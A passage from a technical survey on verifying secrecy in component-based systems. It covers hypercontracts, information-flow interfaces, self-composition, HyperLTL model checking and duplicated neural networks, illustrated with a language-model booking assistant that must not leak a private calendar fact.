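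A second example applies the quotient to a car's perception module. The images are divided into regions, and the module's outputs for any two images from the same region must differ by at most ε. Suppose ε is 0.5 m and the existing module guarantees 0.2 m by day, 0.4 m at dusk and 0.9 m at night. The quotient can then be refined to a contract that requires only the 0.5 m bound at night. Incer and colleagues point out that this contract states exactly what needs fixing without describing the existing module.

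In their model, however, the old and new components determine the same output, so composition keeps only the images on which they agree, while a car will also encounter the others. The derived contract makes more sense as a target for retraining the module. Alternatively, the new component could have its own output, and a selector could choose between the two outputs.

### Conic hypercontracts

A general compset may have to be listed member by member. With the 16 traces of the booking network, there are 65,536 possible components. A downward-closed compset has a shorter description, because it is enough to list its maximal components, the ones to which no trace can be added without violating the requirement. Incer and colleagues write

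H = ⟨M₁, …, M_k⟩ = 2^M₁ ∪ … ∪ 2^M_k

and call H k-conic. A hypercontract made of such compsets is a conic hypercontract. An ordinary trace property is 1-conic. When there are infinitely many traces, a list of this kind may not exist. "The component has finitely many traces" is a downward-closed requirement with no maximal component, since one more trace can always be added.

N is 4-conic in the booking network. Its maximal components are the sets of all traces that satisfy one of these conditions:

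- O = 0
- O = 1
- O = P
- O = 1 − P

To check a network against N, one can check whether it fits inside one of the four. This replaces a question about pairs of runs with four questions about single runs. The leaking network fits in none of the four, because it offers each slot at least once, offers the afternoon on one free morning, and never offers the morning when P = 0.

Composition and quotient can be computed from these lists. Composing a k-conic compset with a k′-conic one means intersecting every pair of maximal components, one from each. There are kk′ pairs, so the result is at most kk′-conic. For example, "X is a function of P" and "O is a function of X" are both 4-conic, which gives 16 intersections. Only 12 are distinct, because when X is constant, the four functions from X to O give only two distinct results.

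The quotient can grow much faster. Let H be k-conic and H′ be k′-conic. The quotient of H by H′ contains the components that give a member of H when composed with any member of H′. For each maximal component M′ of H′, we choose a maximal component M of H to contain the result. A component in the quotient must then fit inside M ∪ ¬M′ for every M′ and its chosen M. There are k choices for each of the k′ maximal components, so the quotient is at most k^k′-conic.

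This bound is loose for L's implementations, which are the quotient of N by "X is a function of P". Both properties are 4-conic, so the bound is 4⁴ = 256. The quotient is "O is a function of P and X", which has only 16 maximal components, one for each way of assigning an offer to the four combinations of P and X. A program that tried the choices one by one would still go through all 256.

Growth is not a problem if the existing part has an ordinary contract, because k′ is then 1 and, by the bound, the quotient is no longer than the system contract. This was the case for the selector. Engineers can therefore limit growth by specifying the exact behavior of simple components. If R's contract requires X = P, and not just that X be some function of P, the quotient for L has 4 maximal components instead of 16. However, R may then no longer send anything else, even if it would be harmless.

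### How large noninterference is

With n public bits there are 2ⁿ possible public inputs. A function with one output bit assigns 0 or 1 to each of them, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. Each function f gives one maximal component, the set of all traces with O = f(P), so "O is a function of n public bits" is 2^(2ⁿ)-conic. The last two columns of the table give the bounds for combining two requirements of this size.

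| Public bits n | Maximal components | Composition, at most | Quotient, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 2 | 16 | 256 | 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3 | 256 | 65,536 | 2²⁰⁴⁸, about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶ |
| 10 | 2¹⁰²⁴, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2^(2¹⁰³⁴) |

Logicians found this count independently, though it does not appear in *Hypercontracts*. In team semantics, a formula describes a set of assignments (a "team"), much as a hyperproperty describes a set of traces. *The Expressive Power of Modal Dependence Logic* (2014) proves that the statement "q is a function of p₁, …, pₙ" has up to 2^(2ⁿ) maximal teams. *Dimension in team semantics* (2023) compares how fast this number grows for several kinds of statement and finds that it grows faster for functional dependence than for all but one of the others. Noninterference is therefore close to the worst case for a method based on lists.

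For AI components with large inputs, such lists are too long to write. A public message of a hundred tokens can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ values, so there are about 2^(10⁴⁷⁰) functions from the message to a yes-or-no answer. That number has about 3 × 10⁴⁶⁹ digits. The count is the same whether the secret is one bit or a million-page medical file, because the allowed functions don't depend on the secret.

The count depends on how many inputs the requirement allows the component to treat differently, which can be smaller than the total number of inputs. In the perception example, the requirement treats all images in a region alike. If the output is a distance from 0 to 100 m in steps of 0.1 m and ε is 0.5 m, each region has 996 maximal ranges of output. Three regions then give 996³, or about a billion, maximal components, however many images each region contains. An engineer could lower the count for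 L by sorting public messages into four classes and requiring the offer to depend only on the class, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 functions. But L would then have to answer every message in a class the same way, which language models don't do reliably.

### Shorter descriptions

The requirement that any two traces with the same P have the same O fits on one line, and its HyperLTL formula grows only in proportion to n. An explicit list is long because it contains every function that the requirement allows.

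A symbolic description can avoid this, but only if the language suits the requirement. For n = 1, one can write N as "when P = 0, the offer is always the morning or always the afternoon, and when P = 1, it is always the morning or always the afternoon". This uses two disjunctions in place of four maximal components. For n bits, the same pattern needs 2ⁿ disjunctions. For n = 10, that is 1,024, far fewer than the 2¹⁰²⁴ items in a list. This is the minimum, because *The Expressive Power of Modal Dependence Logic* shows that a formula with d disjunctions of this kind has at most 2^d maximal teams. *On the Succinctness of Atoms of Dependency* (2019) restates the consequence that a formula for dependence in such a language has a length of at least 2ⁿ, which is more than 10³⁰ for a hundred public bits. A language with "depends only on" as a basic statement needs only the names of the n + 1 variables.

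Incer and colleagues have another reason to prefer formulas to sets. In their theory, every trace records every variable in the system. Adding a variable therefore changes every compset, including those for components that never use it, but the formula "O depends only on P" stays the same. For this reason they assume a logic whose formulas stand for compsets and whose "and" and "or" match the lattice operations, though they do not say which logic.

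Besides having a short formula for each contract, a tool must be able to compute compositions and quotients. The quotient refers to every possible member of another compset, and its exact result may have no short formula in the chosen language. Ordinary contracts already have this problem. Narter and colleagues show that eliminating a variable from GR(1) formulas can give a result that GR(1) cannot express, so their procedures compute a safe approximation instead. Hypercontracts would probably need something similar. Another option is to restrict the language to statements about which variables may influence which others, as information-flow interfaces do.

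### Requirements that certain runs exist

Conic hypercontracts cover only downward-closed requirements. The assumption that A needs in the xor network is of a different kind. Let W be everything an outsider sees apart from Z, the bit that A publishes. A's hypercontract could be:

- **Environments:** for any W that can occur, all four combinations of S and K can occur with it, and the environment leaves Z to A.
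- **Closed system:** for any W and Z that can occur together, both values of S can occur with them.

A meets this contract because Z is consistent with both values of S as long as K can take either value. But B publishes K, so W includes K and each value of W allows only one value of K. B is therefore not an acceptable environment for A, and the check fails before anyone connects the two. Removing traces can break both parts of this contract, so maximal components cannot describe it, and only the general theory covers it.

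Interval contracts are a compromise. An interval compset [L, R] contains all components K with L ⊆ K ⊆ R. Here L and R are sets of traces, not the planner and the records agent. The component must be able to produce every trace in L and may produce only traces in R. Such a contract could require both slots to remain possible on free mornings for both values of S. Changing a language model's sampling settings would violate this contract if it removed one of these options.

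The operations on intervals are cheap:

[L, R] ∥ [L′, R′] = [L ∩ L′, R ∩ R′]

[L, R] / [L′, R′] = [L, R ∪ ¬R′], defined only if L ⊆ L′.

The condition is needed because a network can produce a trace only if all its components can. For full contracts, the condition is very restrictive. Incer Romeo shows that two interval contracts can be composed only if both have the same lower bound L, for the environments and for the closed systems. Every component would have to guarantee the same list of possible runs, which is hard to arrange when different suppliers write the contracts.

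### Extensions and tools

The 2021 version of *Hypercontracts* also connects the theory to interface automata, state machines that describe the order in which a component sends and accepts messages. When two interface automata are combined, an algorithm removes every state from which one component could, by its own outputs, reach a point where it sends a message the other cannot accept. Incer and colleagues prove that a class of hypercontracts gives the same result, with the removal built into the composition formula. Each compset in this class has a single largest component, so the class cannot express noninterference. The same four researchers wrote about the subject again in *From Interface Automata to Hypercontracts* (2022).

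The version of hypercontracts based on sets of traces records what can happen but not how often, so it cannot express the requirement that an offer be equally probable whatever S is. Incer Romeo's claim that hypercontracts cover all known properties used in security and machine learning is therefore too strong for this version. The general theory might handle the requirement by using probability distributions as components, but someone would first have to define a suitable order and composition for them.

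Software is further behind. The program in Incer Romeo's thesis and Pacti both work only with ordinary contracts, and Incer and colleagues remarked in 2024 that practical algorithms for contracts had made less progress than the theory. In their 2026 survey of related work, Narter and colleagues say the operations on hypercontracts are defined "semantically", meaning as operations on sets, with no procedure for computing them from formulas. A brief search in October 2026 found no tool that composes hypercontracts or computes their quotients. For now, engineers would have to derive these contracts by hand, as in the booking example, and use other tools to check each component against them.

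## Checking a network for forbidden information flows

No tool can compute with hypercontracts yet, so a simpler language that still covers secrecy would be useful. *Information-Flow Interfaces* (Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues, 2020) proposes one in which a contract only lists which variables must not influence which others. Such a contract doesn't describe what a component computes, but it lets a computer check a network very quickly by searching for paths in a graph.

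### Three lists of forbidden flows

Information flows from one variable to another if the value of one influences the value of the other. Below, S → O means a flow from S to O, and S ↛ O means a ban on that flow. An information-flow interface names a component's inputs, which the environment sets, and its outputs, which the component sets. It then contains three lists of bans:

- The **assumption** covers flows into the inputs. The environment must not create them.
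- The **guarantee** covers flows into the outputs. The component must not create them by itself.
- The **property** also covers flows into the outputs, but these must not arise even when the component and its environment act together.

Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues (2024), in *Information-flow interfaces*, the journal version of the theory, call the guarantee an open-guarantee and the property a closed-guarantee.

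The check works as follows:

1. Take a ban from the property, such as S ↛ O, and start at S.
2. Follow every step that the other two lists allow. Steps by the component and steps by the environment must alternate.
3. If a path reaches O, reject the interface. The path shows how the leak could happen.

An interface that passes this check is well-formed, so no component that satisfies the guarantee can produce a flow that the property bans in any environment that satisfies the assumption. The search is small even for a large network, since 200 variables allow at most 200 × 200 = 40,000 steps.

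### The vehicle immobiliser

The main example in the 2020 paper is an immobiliser, a device that stops thieves from starting a car without its key. The engine control unit encrypts a random number with a secret key and sends it to the immobiliser, which holds the same secret key. The ignition stays blocked unless the immobiliser sends back the right reply. The messages travel over the CAN bus, a shared line common in cars that has no security features of its own. The requirement is that the secret key never reaches the bus.

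Bartocci and colleagues show how an interface for this system can go wrong. Its inputs are the secret key (key) and the messages from the engine unit (ecu) and the immobiliser (imm). Its outputs are the bus traffic (can) and a debug port (deb).

- Assumption: key ↛ ecu and key ↛ imm.
- Guarantee: key ↛ can.
- Property: key ↛ can.

The search finds the path

key → deb → ecu → can.

The component sends the key to the debug port, the environment passes the debug output to the engine unit, and the component puts the engine unit's message on the bus. Neither side has violated its part of the contract, because the component did not by itself pass the key to the bus, and the environment only forwarded what came out of the debug port. An engineer could not say which of them is at fault, so the theory puts the property in a third list.

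In *Information-flow Interfaces*, Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues (2022) considered a simpler design in which guarantees apply to the whole system. They rejected it because the test for whether two parts fit together would exclude correct designs. With a separate property, designers can decide which part has to block a route. In this example, the simplest repair is to ban key → deb. Banning deb → ecu instead would leave the route open through imm and require a second ban.

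The steps must alternate because not every combination of allowed flows can occur in one component. A component with the guarantee above may let key reach deb or let deb reach can, but not both, since key would then reach can. A search that joined these two steps would report a leak that no permitted component can cause. The journal version proves that alternating paths give exactly the flows that a permitted component and a permitted environment can create together.

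The method also helps divide the work. In the example, suppliers provide the key storage and the bus, while one team designs the engine unit and the immobiliser. The team starts by assuming key ↛ can. But the bus broadcasts whatever the two devices send, so this assumption fails unless the team guarantees key ↛ ecu and key ↛ imm. Once the team makes these guarantees, two groups can build the devices separately.

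Read literally, these guarantees are too strict, because the right reply to a given challenge depends on the secret key, so the key does influence imm. The design makes sense only if the engineers count encryption as stopping the flow. They can do so under the theory, since whoever examines the component defines what counts as a flow, but someone must then justify the encryption separately.

### The booking network

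For a single round with no reply from the client, the check goes like this:

1. **List the variables.** The calendar sets P and S, R sets X, and L sets O. M forwards O unaltered, so it needs no variable of its own.
2. **Write L's lists.** The property is S ↛ O. L has no direct access to S, so it can also guarantee S ↛ O.
3. **Search L's interface.** The path S → X → O completes the banned flow, since whoever sets X could put S in it. L has to read X, so the engineers add the assumption S ↛ X.
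4. **Write R's lists.** R guarantees S ↛ X.
5. **Combine the interfaces.** R's guarantee satisfies L's assumption. But P influences X, so S could still reach X through P. The rules for combining interfaces trace L's assumption back to P and give the network a new assumption, S ↛ P.
6. **Search the network.** No step leads out of S any more, so S ↛ O holds.

The new assumption is the condition that failed in the two-run component described earlier, where P always equalled S. Here the engineers calculate it. The leaking R breaks the guarantee in step 4 because it lets S influence X, and the engineers don't have to examine L.

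If the client can reply, the reply C becomes a new input of L, and the search finds the path S → C → O. For example, the client might have heard about the medical visit from a colleague and mention it. L has to read the replies, so the engineers block this path by adding the assumption S ↛ C. The loop between O and C is harmless because S never enters it. Assuming S ↛ C is stricter than the earlier HyperLTL requirement, which compares only runs in which the client has given the same replies so far. If the client already knows S, an offer that reflects it reveals nothing new.

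The loop becomes dangerous if R also keeps a log of everything it reads. Suppose a receptionist who can read the log sometimes joins the client's email thread. The search then finds S → log → C → O, which has the same form as the route through the debug port. R kept S out of X, the receptionist passed on only what was in the log, and L only read a reply.

| Network | Path | Ban that closes it | Who has to keep the ban |
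|---|---|---|---|
| No replies | S → X → O | S ↛ X | R |
| No replies | S → P → X → O | S ↛ P | The calendar |
| Replies | S → C → O | S ↛ C | The client |
| Replies and a log | S → log → C → O | S ↛ log, or log ↛ C | R, or whoever can read the log |

### What the theorems cover

Two interfaces are compatible if they have no outputs in common and their combined guarantee covers every assumption about a variable that one of them now sets. The theorem on incremental design shows that the order of assembly doesn't matter. If F is compatible with F′, and their combination is compatible with F″, then F′ is compatible with F″, and F is compatible with the combination of F′ and F″. A supplier can therefore test whether two parts are compatible without knowing the rest of the design.

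Refinement works as it does for ordinary contracts, except that the new interface must also keep every ban in the property. According to the theorem on independent implementation, if F₁ is compatible with F₂, then any refinement of F₁ is also compatible with F₂, and the new combination refines the old one. Bartocci and colleagues also claim that combining two compatible, well-formed interfaces always gives a well-formed one.

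The statements about compatibility hold, but the booking network provides counterexamples to the other two claims:

- **Well-formed combinations.** R with the log and L with its assumptions about X and C are each well-formed, and they are compatible. Their combination still contains the path S → log → C → O. L's interface cannot exclude this path, because the log is not one of L's variables. The published proof overlooks paths that leave one interface's variables and come back.
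- **Refined combinations.** Suppose there is no log, and L's interface lists S ↛ O only as a guarantee and not as a property. A version of L without the assumption S ↛ C then counts as a refinement, because it assumes less. But the combined network loses the property S ↛ O, since the client may now pass on S.

The engineers can easily avoid both problems by writing S ↛ O as a property of the finished network, searching that network again, and keeping the assumptions under which it passed. Any new component that keeps the old guarantee is then safe under the same assumptions. This is convenient for language models, because L only has to guarantee that it has no direct access to S. Replacing the model without changing its connections, or changing its sampling settings, preserves this guarantee and so requires no new evidence.

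The journal version also turns interfaces into information-flow contracts. Each contract pairs the set of all flow patterns the environment may have with the set of all those the component may have. This resembles a hypercontract, but there are far fewer flow patterns than sets of traces. Without the log, R has only four possible patterns, depending on whether P influences X and whether S does, while the booking network had 65,536 possible sets of traces.

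Bartocci and colleagues state that combining two interfaces and then translating the result into a contract gives the same contract as translating each interface first and then combining. One of their examples, in which x can influence y only through s, contradicts this. The combined contract requires any component with x → y to also have x → s and s → y, while the combined interface allows x → y without this condition. The interface therefore permits more than it should, which is a safe error for this check.

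### Bans that change over time

A stateful interface is a finite state machine with separate lists for each state. For the immobiliser, nothing may reach the bus or the debug port during initialisation, the ordinary bans apply during operation, and everything may reach the port in debug mode. In a second example, distance sensors and a wheel sensor share a bus, and wheel data must not influence the brakes. If only one sensor may use the bus at a time, the bus needs no assumptions about its surroundings while the wheel sensor uses it.

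The search examines one state at a time, so it misses a path that starts in one state and continues in another. If L receives S while talking to the calendar's owner and then switches to a client, no single state contains the whole path. The engineers would have to clear L's context, the text it has received so far, at every switch.

The 2020 paper connects stateful interfaces to traces. By its definition, x does not flow to y at a given time if, for any two traces, some trace combines the value of x from one with the value of y from the other at that time. Consider a rule that bans x → y until some time t and x → z from then on. The paper gives three readings of this rule, which differ in how freely t can vary:

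| Reading | When the ban changes | Order of quantifiers | Logic that can express it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | At the same time in all traces | ∃t ∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ | Linear-time epistemic logic |
| Structure-aware | At a time fixed for each trace π | ∀π ∃t ∀π′ ∃π″ | None known in 2020 |
| Unstructured | At a time that can differ for each pair of traces | ∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ ∃t | HyperLTL |

Linear-time epistemic logic is LTL with an added operator for what an observer knows. It and HyperLTL can each express properties that the other cannot. The strong reading implies the structure-aware one, which implies the unstructured one. This follows from the order of the quantifiers, although the paper prints these inclusions in reverse. The structure-aware reading seems the most natural for the booking network, because the calendar's owner might agree to release a fact in round 2 of one run and round 5 of another.

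*Flavours of Sequential Information Flow* (Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues, 2021) covers more variants of such rules and proves that HyperLTL cannot express most of them. One difficulty is that HyperLTL compares two runs step by step, but the runs may change state at different steps, such as 1 and 3.

### What should count as a flow

With the trace definition above, the path check can miss a flow. In the xor network, B publishes a random bit K, and A publishes Z = S xor K. Suppose another component reads K and Z and outputs K xor Z, which always equals S. By the trace definition, S does not flow to Z in A, because every value of S can occur with every value of Z. The other two components never read S. The search therefore finds no path from S, although the network outputs S. Bartocci and colleagues describe their theory as independent of the definition of a flow, but it is reliable only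 for definitions under which every flow through the network follows a path of flows through the components.

A safer definition counts a flow from x to y whenever changing x can change y while all other inputs, including random draws, stay fixed. Under this definition, A has the flow S → Z, so the search finds the leak. If every loop has a delay, the search finds every flow between the listed variables, by the earlier substitution argument for deterministic noninterference.

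The search can raise false alarms. If one component copies S into two variables and another outputs the xor of the two, the output is always 0. The search still reports a flow from S, because it follows each connection separately. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (2026) describes the same problem in chip design. In its example, a is 1 if c and d are both 1, b is 1 if c is 0 and d is 1, and y is 1 if a and b are both 1. Since a and b are never both 1, y is always 0. But a tool that tracks the influence of c from gate to gate can mark y as influenced by c, even if its rule for each gate is exact. The paper improves the rules for individual blocks of a circuit and leaves this kind of false alarm to future work.

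The check would also reject the selector from the discussion of hypercontracts, although that network kept S secret. The secrecy depended on two parts computing the same function of P, and a list of bans cannot express that equality. A ban also cannot permit partial disclosure. If the calendar's owner lets clients learn one fact about S, the search still finds a path from S through that fact to O.

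### Language models and the wiring

The attention mechanism of a language model lets each new token depend on everything in the model's context. Unlike a logic gate, a language model has no exact rule for when an input affects the output, so the cautious choice is to assume that everything in the context can reach the output. An instruction such as "do not mention the medical visit" does not remove the flow, because the visit is still in the context. To keep S out of the offers, the engineers therefore have to keep it out of L's context.

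If the same L exchanges messages with both the calendar's owner and the client, the owner may mention the visit, and S can then reach the offer. The engineers could instead run two copies of the model with separate contexts and no shared memory, and let only X pass between them. The copies can have the same weights, provided nobody trains the model on the owner's conversations.

The search cannot find a path through an unlisted channel. An agent that can write files has an output for every file it can change, and another agent that can read those files has matching inputs. Agents that can run code may also set up new channels while the system is running.

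The wiring is therefore an assumption, and the engineers have to check it like any other. In the booking network, they would have to make sure that L has no password for the calendar, that R and L share no storage apart from X, and that R takes the same time to write its message whatever the value of S. If they cannot rule out a channel, they should add it to the list of variables and run the search again.

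## Proving that a component meets its contract

The path search assumes that every guarantee holds, so it must still be shown that R keeps S out of X and that L's offer depends only on what its contract allows. For an ordinary contract (A, G), this means proving K ∩ A ⊆ G, which standard verification tools can do for ordinary software. A secrecy guarantee is about pairs of runs, so engineers usually turn each pair into a single run of a larger system.

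### Two copies of the planner

In self-composition, engineers run two copies of a component side by side and treat them as one combined component. A pair of runs of the original is then a single run of the combined component, so "no two runs with the same P have different offers" becomes an ordinary trace property.

Suppose for the moment that L reads both calendar bits itself and has to protect S without help from R. The engineers number the variables of the two copies and give the conditions to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that there are none. A safe planner computes O = P, so the query is

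P₁ = P₂, S₁ ≠ S₂, O₁ = P₁, O₂ = P₂, O₁ ≠ O₂.

The solver returns "unsatisfiable", because the conditions imply O₁ = P₁ = P₂ = O₂, which contradicts the last one. This answer is a proof for all inputs. A leaking planner offers the morning only if it is free and S = 0, so the query becomes

P₁ = P₂, S₁ ≠ S₂, O₁ = (P₁ and not S₁), O₂ = (P₂ and not S₂), O₁ ≠ O₂.

Now the solver returns P₁ = P₂ = 1, S₁ = 0, S₂ = 1, O₁ = 1, O₂ = 0. These are the two runs that showed the leak in the first table, and the engineers can replay them. If the planner sampled its answers, the engineers would also require both copies to use the same random draw.

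In the actual network, L reads X and not S, and its hypercontract assumes that X is a function of P. This assumption also fits into the query. When the assumption and the guarantee both concern pairs of runs, a component implements the hypercontract exactly when every pair of its traces that satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee. If some pair satisfied the assumption and broke the guarantee, an environment that allowed only those two traces would be acceptable, and the closed system would fail in it. The query for L is therefore

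P₁ = P₂, X₁ = X₂, O₁ = X₁, O₂ = X₂, O₁ ≠ O₂,

which is unsatisfiable. For R, the engineers ask for equal P, different S and different X. The safe R passes and the leaking R fails. So although no tool composes hypercontracts yet, ordinary solvers can check components against hypercontracts of this kind.

When the client can reply, the runs last for many rounds. For a circuit and a HyperLTL formula with k "for every" quantifiers, Finkbeiner describes a general construction that combines k copies of the circuit with a monitor circuit that recognises violations. For the booking network, the monitor needs one bit of memory to record whether P and the client's replies have been the same across the copies so far. It raises an alarm if the offers differ while that bit is still set. A standard model checker then looks for a run of the combined circuit that raises the alarm.

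Checking several copies of a component together enlarges the state space. Two copies of a component with 1,000 states can have a million joint states, and each further copy can multiply this number by 1,000.

### Model checking HyperLTL

Self-composition works when all the quantifiers are "for every" or all are "there exists". Finkbeiner also describes an algorithm for any HyperLTL formula and any finite-state model:

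1. Negate the formula, so that it describes an error.
2. Translate the part after the quantifiers into an automaton that reads several runs at once and accepts the combinations that satisfy it.
3. Remove the quantifiers one by one, starting with the innermost. For "there exists", restrict that run to the runs the system can produce and then drop it from the automaton's input. For "for every", use the fact that "every run satisfies φ" means "no run violates φ", which requires complementing the automaton, that is, building one that accepts exactly what the old one rejected.
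4. When no quantifiers remain, check whether the automaton accepts anything. If it does, the system violates the requirement.

Complementing the automaton requires the most computation, because the new automaton can be exponentially larger than the old one. The table shows how the computational complexity depends on the size of the system's model, with the formula held fixed.

| Quantifiers | Example | Any finite model | Model without cycles |
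|---|---|---|---|
| All of one kind | Observational determinism | NL | NL |
| One switch | Noninference, generalized noninterference | PSPACE | NP or coNP |
| Two switches | "For every, there exists, for every" | EXPSPACE | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |

NL problems need working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the model's size, and computers can solve them in polynomial time. PSPACE includes the already hard problem of checking groups of agents, and EXPSPACE includes provably harder problems. A booking session with a fixed maximum number of rounds has a model without cycles, which in principle makes one switch easier to check, but writing out all the rounds makes the model bigger.

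Engineers who replace one guarantee with another also want to know whether the new one implies the old one for every possible component. The tool EAHyper can decide this if both formulas use only "for every". For formulas of the form "for every run there exists another", no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that satisfies them exists.

### Requirements that a matching run exists

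A checker can avoid the complement by testing language inclusion. For noninference, it builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that have a lookalike without a sensitive appointment. It then tests whether this automaton accepts every run of the system. The method always gives the right answer for finite models, but it can still be slow.

Another method treats the check as a game. One player, the refuter, builds a run π one step at a time. After each step, the other player, the verifier, extends a run π′ that has to match π. If the verifier has a winning strategy, every π has a matching π′ and the requirement holds. An engineer can supply the strategy by hand, or an algorithm can search for one.

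The verifier may lose even though the requirement holds, because it cannot see the rest of π. Suppose that L picks a slot when it sends the offer if S = 1, and one step earlier if S = 0. The client sees only the offer. Noninference holds, since every run with S = 1 has a corresponding run with S = 0 that ends in the same offer. In the game, however, the verifier must commit to a slot one step before the refuter does, and the refuter can then choose the other slot.

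A prophecy variable repairs this by making the refuter announce something about the future of π, here which slot L will offer. The refuter loses if the announcement is false. With suitable prophecy variables, the game method becomes complete. The dispatcher discussed earlier also had to act without seeing the future, but real dispatchers have that limitation, so its lack of a strategy was a real leak. The verifier in this game is only a device for finding a proof, so its losing the game proves nothing about L.

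Bounded model checking checks a system's behavior only to a fixed depth. To prove a requirement, the checker treats everything undecided at that depth as a failure, and to refute one, it treats everything undecided as a success. If neither attempt works, engineers have to search deeper.

*Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) extends the game to runs that produce the same outputs at different speeds. The formula requires that there is *some* way to pause the two runs so that their outputs line up, and the verifier controls the pauses as well as the runs that must exist. No algorithm can check all such formulas, even for finite models. Earlier methods handled only systems that stop after a fixed number of steps or restricted classes of formulas. The game is complete for those cases and can also prove requirements outside them. Such formulas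 are suitable only when the client cannot notice the pauses, since otherwise a timing leak will pass the check.

### Proofs about program text

A model checker needs a finite model, or at least a good finite approximation. R and M are ordinary programs that may handle text and numbers of any size, so a program logic can be more suitable for them. The classical form is the Hoare triple {A} C {G}, which means that if the program C starts in a state that satisfies A and finishes, the final state satisfies G.

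D'Osualdo, Farzan and Dreyer (2022), in *Proving Hypersafety Compositionally*, work with hyper-triples, which describe several programs at once. A planner that reads both calendar bits keeps S out of its offer if

{P(1) = P(2)} [1: L, 2: L] {O(1) = O(2)},

where P(1) is the value of P in the first copy. The usual proof goes through the copies in lockstep. If both call the same deterministic routine with equal arguments, the results are equal, and the proof continues from there. Nobody has to specify what the routine computes. This is a great advantage, because a full specification is usually much harder to write and prove than the fact that two results agree.

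Lockstep fails when the programs have different shapes. Suppose op(a, b) merges two people's free times, and its supplier has proved two things: the same arguments always give the same result, and swapping them makes no difference. Compare these programs:

- Program 1: x := op(a, b), then z := op(x, x).
- Program 2: x := op(a, b), then y := op(b, a), then z := op(x, y).

The two programs end with the same z, but program 2 has an extra call, so their calls cannot be paired one to one. In D'Osualdo and colleagues' Logic for Hyper-triple Composition, the proof uses the first call of program 1 twice. Determinism shows that this call gives the same result as the first call of program 2, and the swapping rule shows that it gives the same result as the second. So x in program 1 equals both x and y in program 2, and determinism shows that the last calls also give the same result.

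The logic can also combine facts about different numbers of runs. Associativity relates four calls of an operation, and determinism relates two. A library that splits work among many machines may need both to guarantee a repeatable result. A proof can also introduce an auxiliary program, show that programs 1 and 2 both agree with it, and then remove it. The auxiliary program must terminate, because a triple holds trivially when one of its programs never finishes.

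Statements in Hyper Hoare Logic describe whole sets of states instead of a fixed number of programs, so they can require that certain runs exist, or that a program makes at most two database requests on average. Dardinier and Müller, who developed the logic, proved it sound and complete for hyperproperties of terminating runs and checked the proofs by computer.

Engineers can therefore prove that a program leaks. For the leaking planner, the starting condition is that P = 1 in all states and that the set includes a state with S = 0 and one with S = 1. The final condition is that two states have different offers. The starting condition must require both values of S because a set with only one state could not reveal a leak.

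Dardinier and Müller also consider a program that adds a random integer of at most 9 to a secret number and publishes the sum. Anyone who sees 20 knows that the secret is at least 11. The proof of the leak uses two runs with different secrets, where the run with the larger secret draws exactly 9. No run with the smaller secret can produce the same sum, so the program violates generalized noninterference.

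Loops make these proofs harder. For example, a program might subtract 1 from a secret h and add 1 to a public counter until h reaches zero. If all runs start with the same counter value, then after any number of rounds, all runs still in the loop have the same counter value. But runs with different values of h leave the loop after different numbers of rounds, so the final counter reveals h. The simplest loop rule in Hyper Hoare Logic avoids this by requiring all runs to leave the loop after the same number of rounds. For the booking network, this would mean that S must not affect the number of rounds.

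### Valid proofs that do not fit together

Suppose R sends a random bit X that is independent of S, and L computes its offer O from X. R satisfies generalized noninterference. L satisfies ordinary noninterference, meaning that runs that start with the same X end with the same O. Together they satisfy generalized noninterference, at least if L always finishes.

But the logic's basic rule for running one program after another cannot combine the two proofs, because it requires R's final condition to imply L's starting condition. R leaves a set that contains both values of X, and L's proof begins with a set in which all values of X are equal. Since the logic is complete, a proof of the combination exists, but finding it with the basic rules means proving something more detailed about R or L, and contracts are supposed to make that unnecessary.

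Dardinier and Müller add a rule that splits a set of states into smaller sets. Here, each small set contains a state and the partner that generalized noninterference guarantees, which has the same X and the secret of another run. The proof of L applies to each small set separately, and the rule then recombines the results. L must not hang for some values of S and finish for others, because the partner could then disappear from the final set.

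This problem is milder than McCullough's feedback loop, where the conclusion itself was false. Engineers who buy components with proofs attached should still check that the form of each supplier's proof suits the next component.

### Duplicating a neural network

A neural network offers little structure for a program logic because it consists mostly of additions and multiplications with learned numbers. Specialised verifiers instead calculate bounds on its outputs. To prove that one label always scores higher than another for a given set of inputs, a verifier computes a lower bound on the first label's score minus the second's. If this bound is positive, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier splits the problem into cases and tries again.

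Boetius and Leue showed in 2023 how to use such verifiers for requirements about several runs. They build one large network with three parts. A small network in front generates the inputs to compare, several copies of the original network process them, and another small network at the end outputs a number that is at least zero exactly when the requirement holds. The small networks need no training, because the engineers construct them by hand:

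- **Global robustness.** The front part takes an input x and a shift of at most δ, and outputs x and the shifted input. The end part computes ε minus the largest difference between the two outputs.
- **Monotonicity.** The front part takes two inputs and sorts their values for the chosen feature, so that the second is never smaller. The end part subtracts one output from the other. Taking all other features from the first input would correct the overly strict formula criticised earlier.
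- **Fairness.** The front part makes one input for each value of the sensitive attribute and leaves everything else the same. The end part tests whether all copies choose the same class.

Fairness for an attribute with ten values therefore needs ten copies. Two copies would be enough, except when scores tie, if the verifier could choose both attribute values freely. The two-copy version suits the booking requirement better, because a secret text has far too many possible values to give each its own copy.

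Boetius and Leue ran no experiments, so they did not measure how much computation the duplication adds, but the worst case is easy to calculate. Many networks are made of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, and using two copies squares this number. For 50 units, it rises from about 10¹⁵ to about 10³⁰. Good verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations.

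Duplication can also make the bounds less accurate. Suppose a tiny network gives the morning a score of P − 0.4S, with P and S between 0 and 1. For equal P, two scores differ by at most 0.4. A verifier that bounds each copy separately finds only that both scores lie between −0.4 and 1, which allows a difference of up to 1.4. Modern verifiers can track the shared input, but only approximately after many layers. Boetius and Leue point to specialised encodings that interleave the two copies to make the bounds more accurate.

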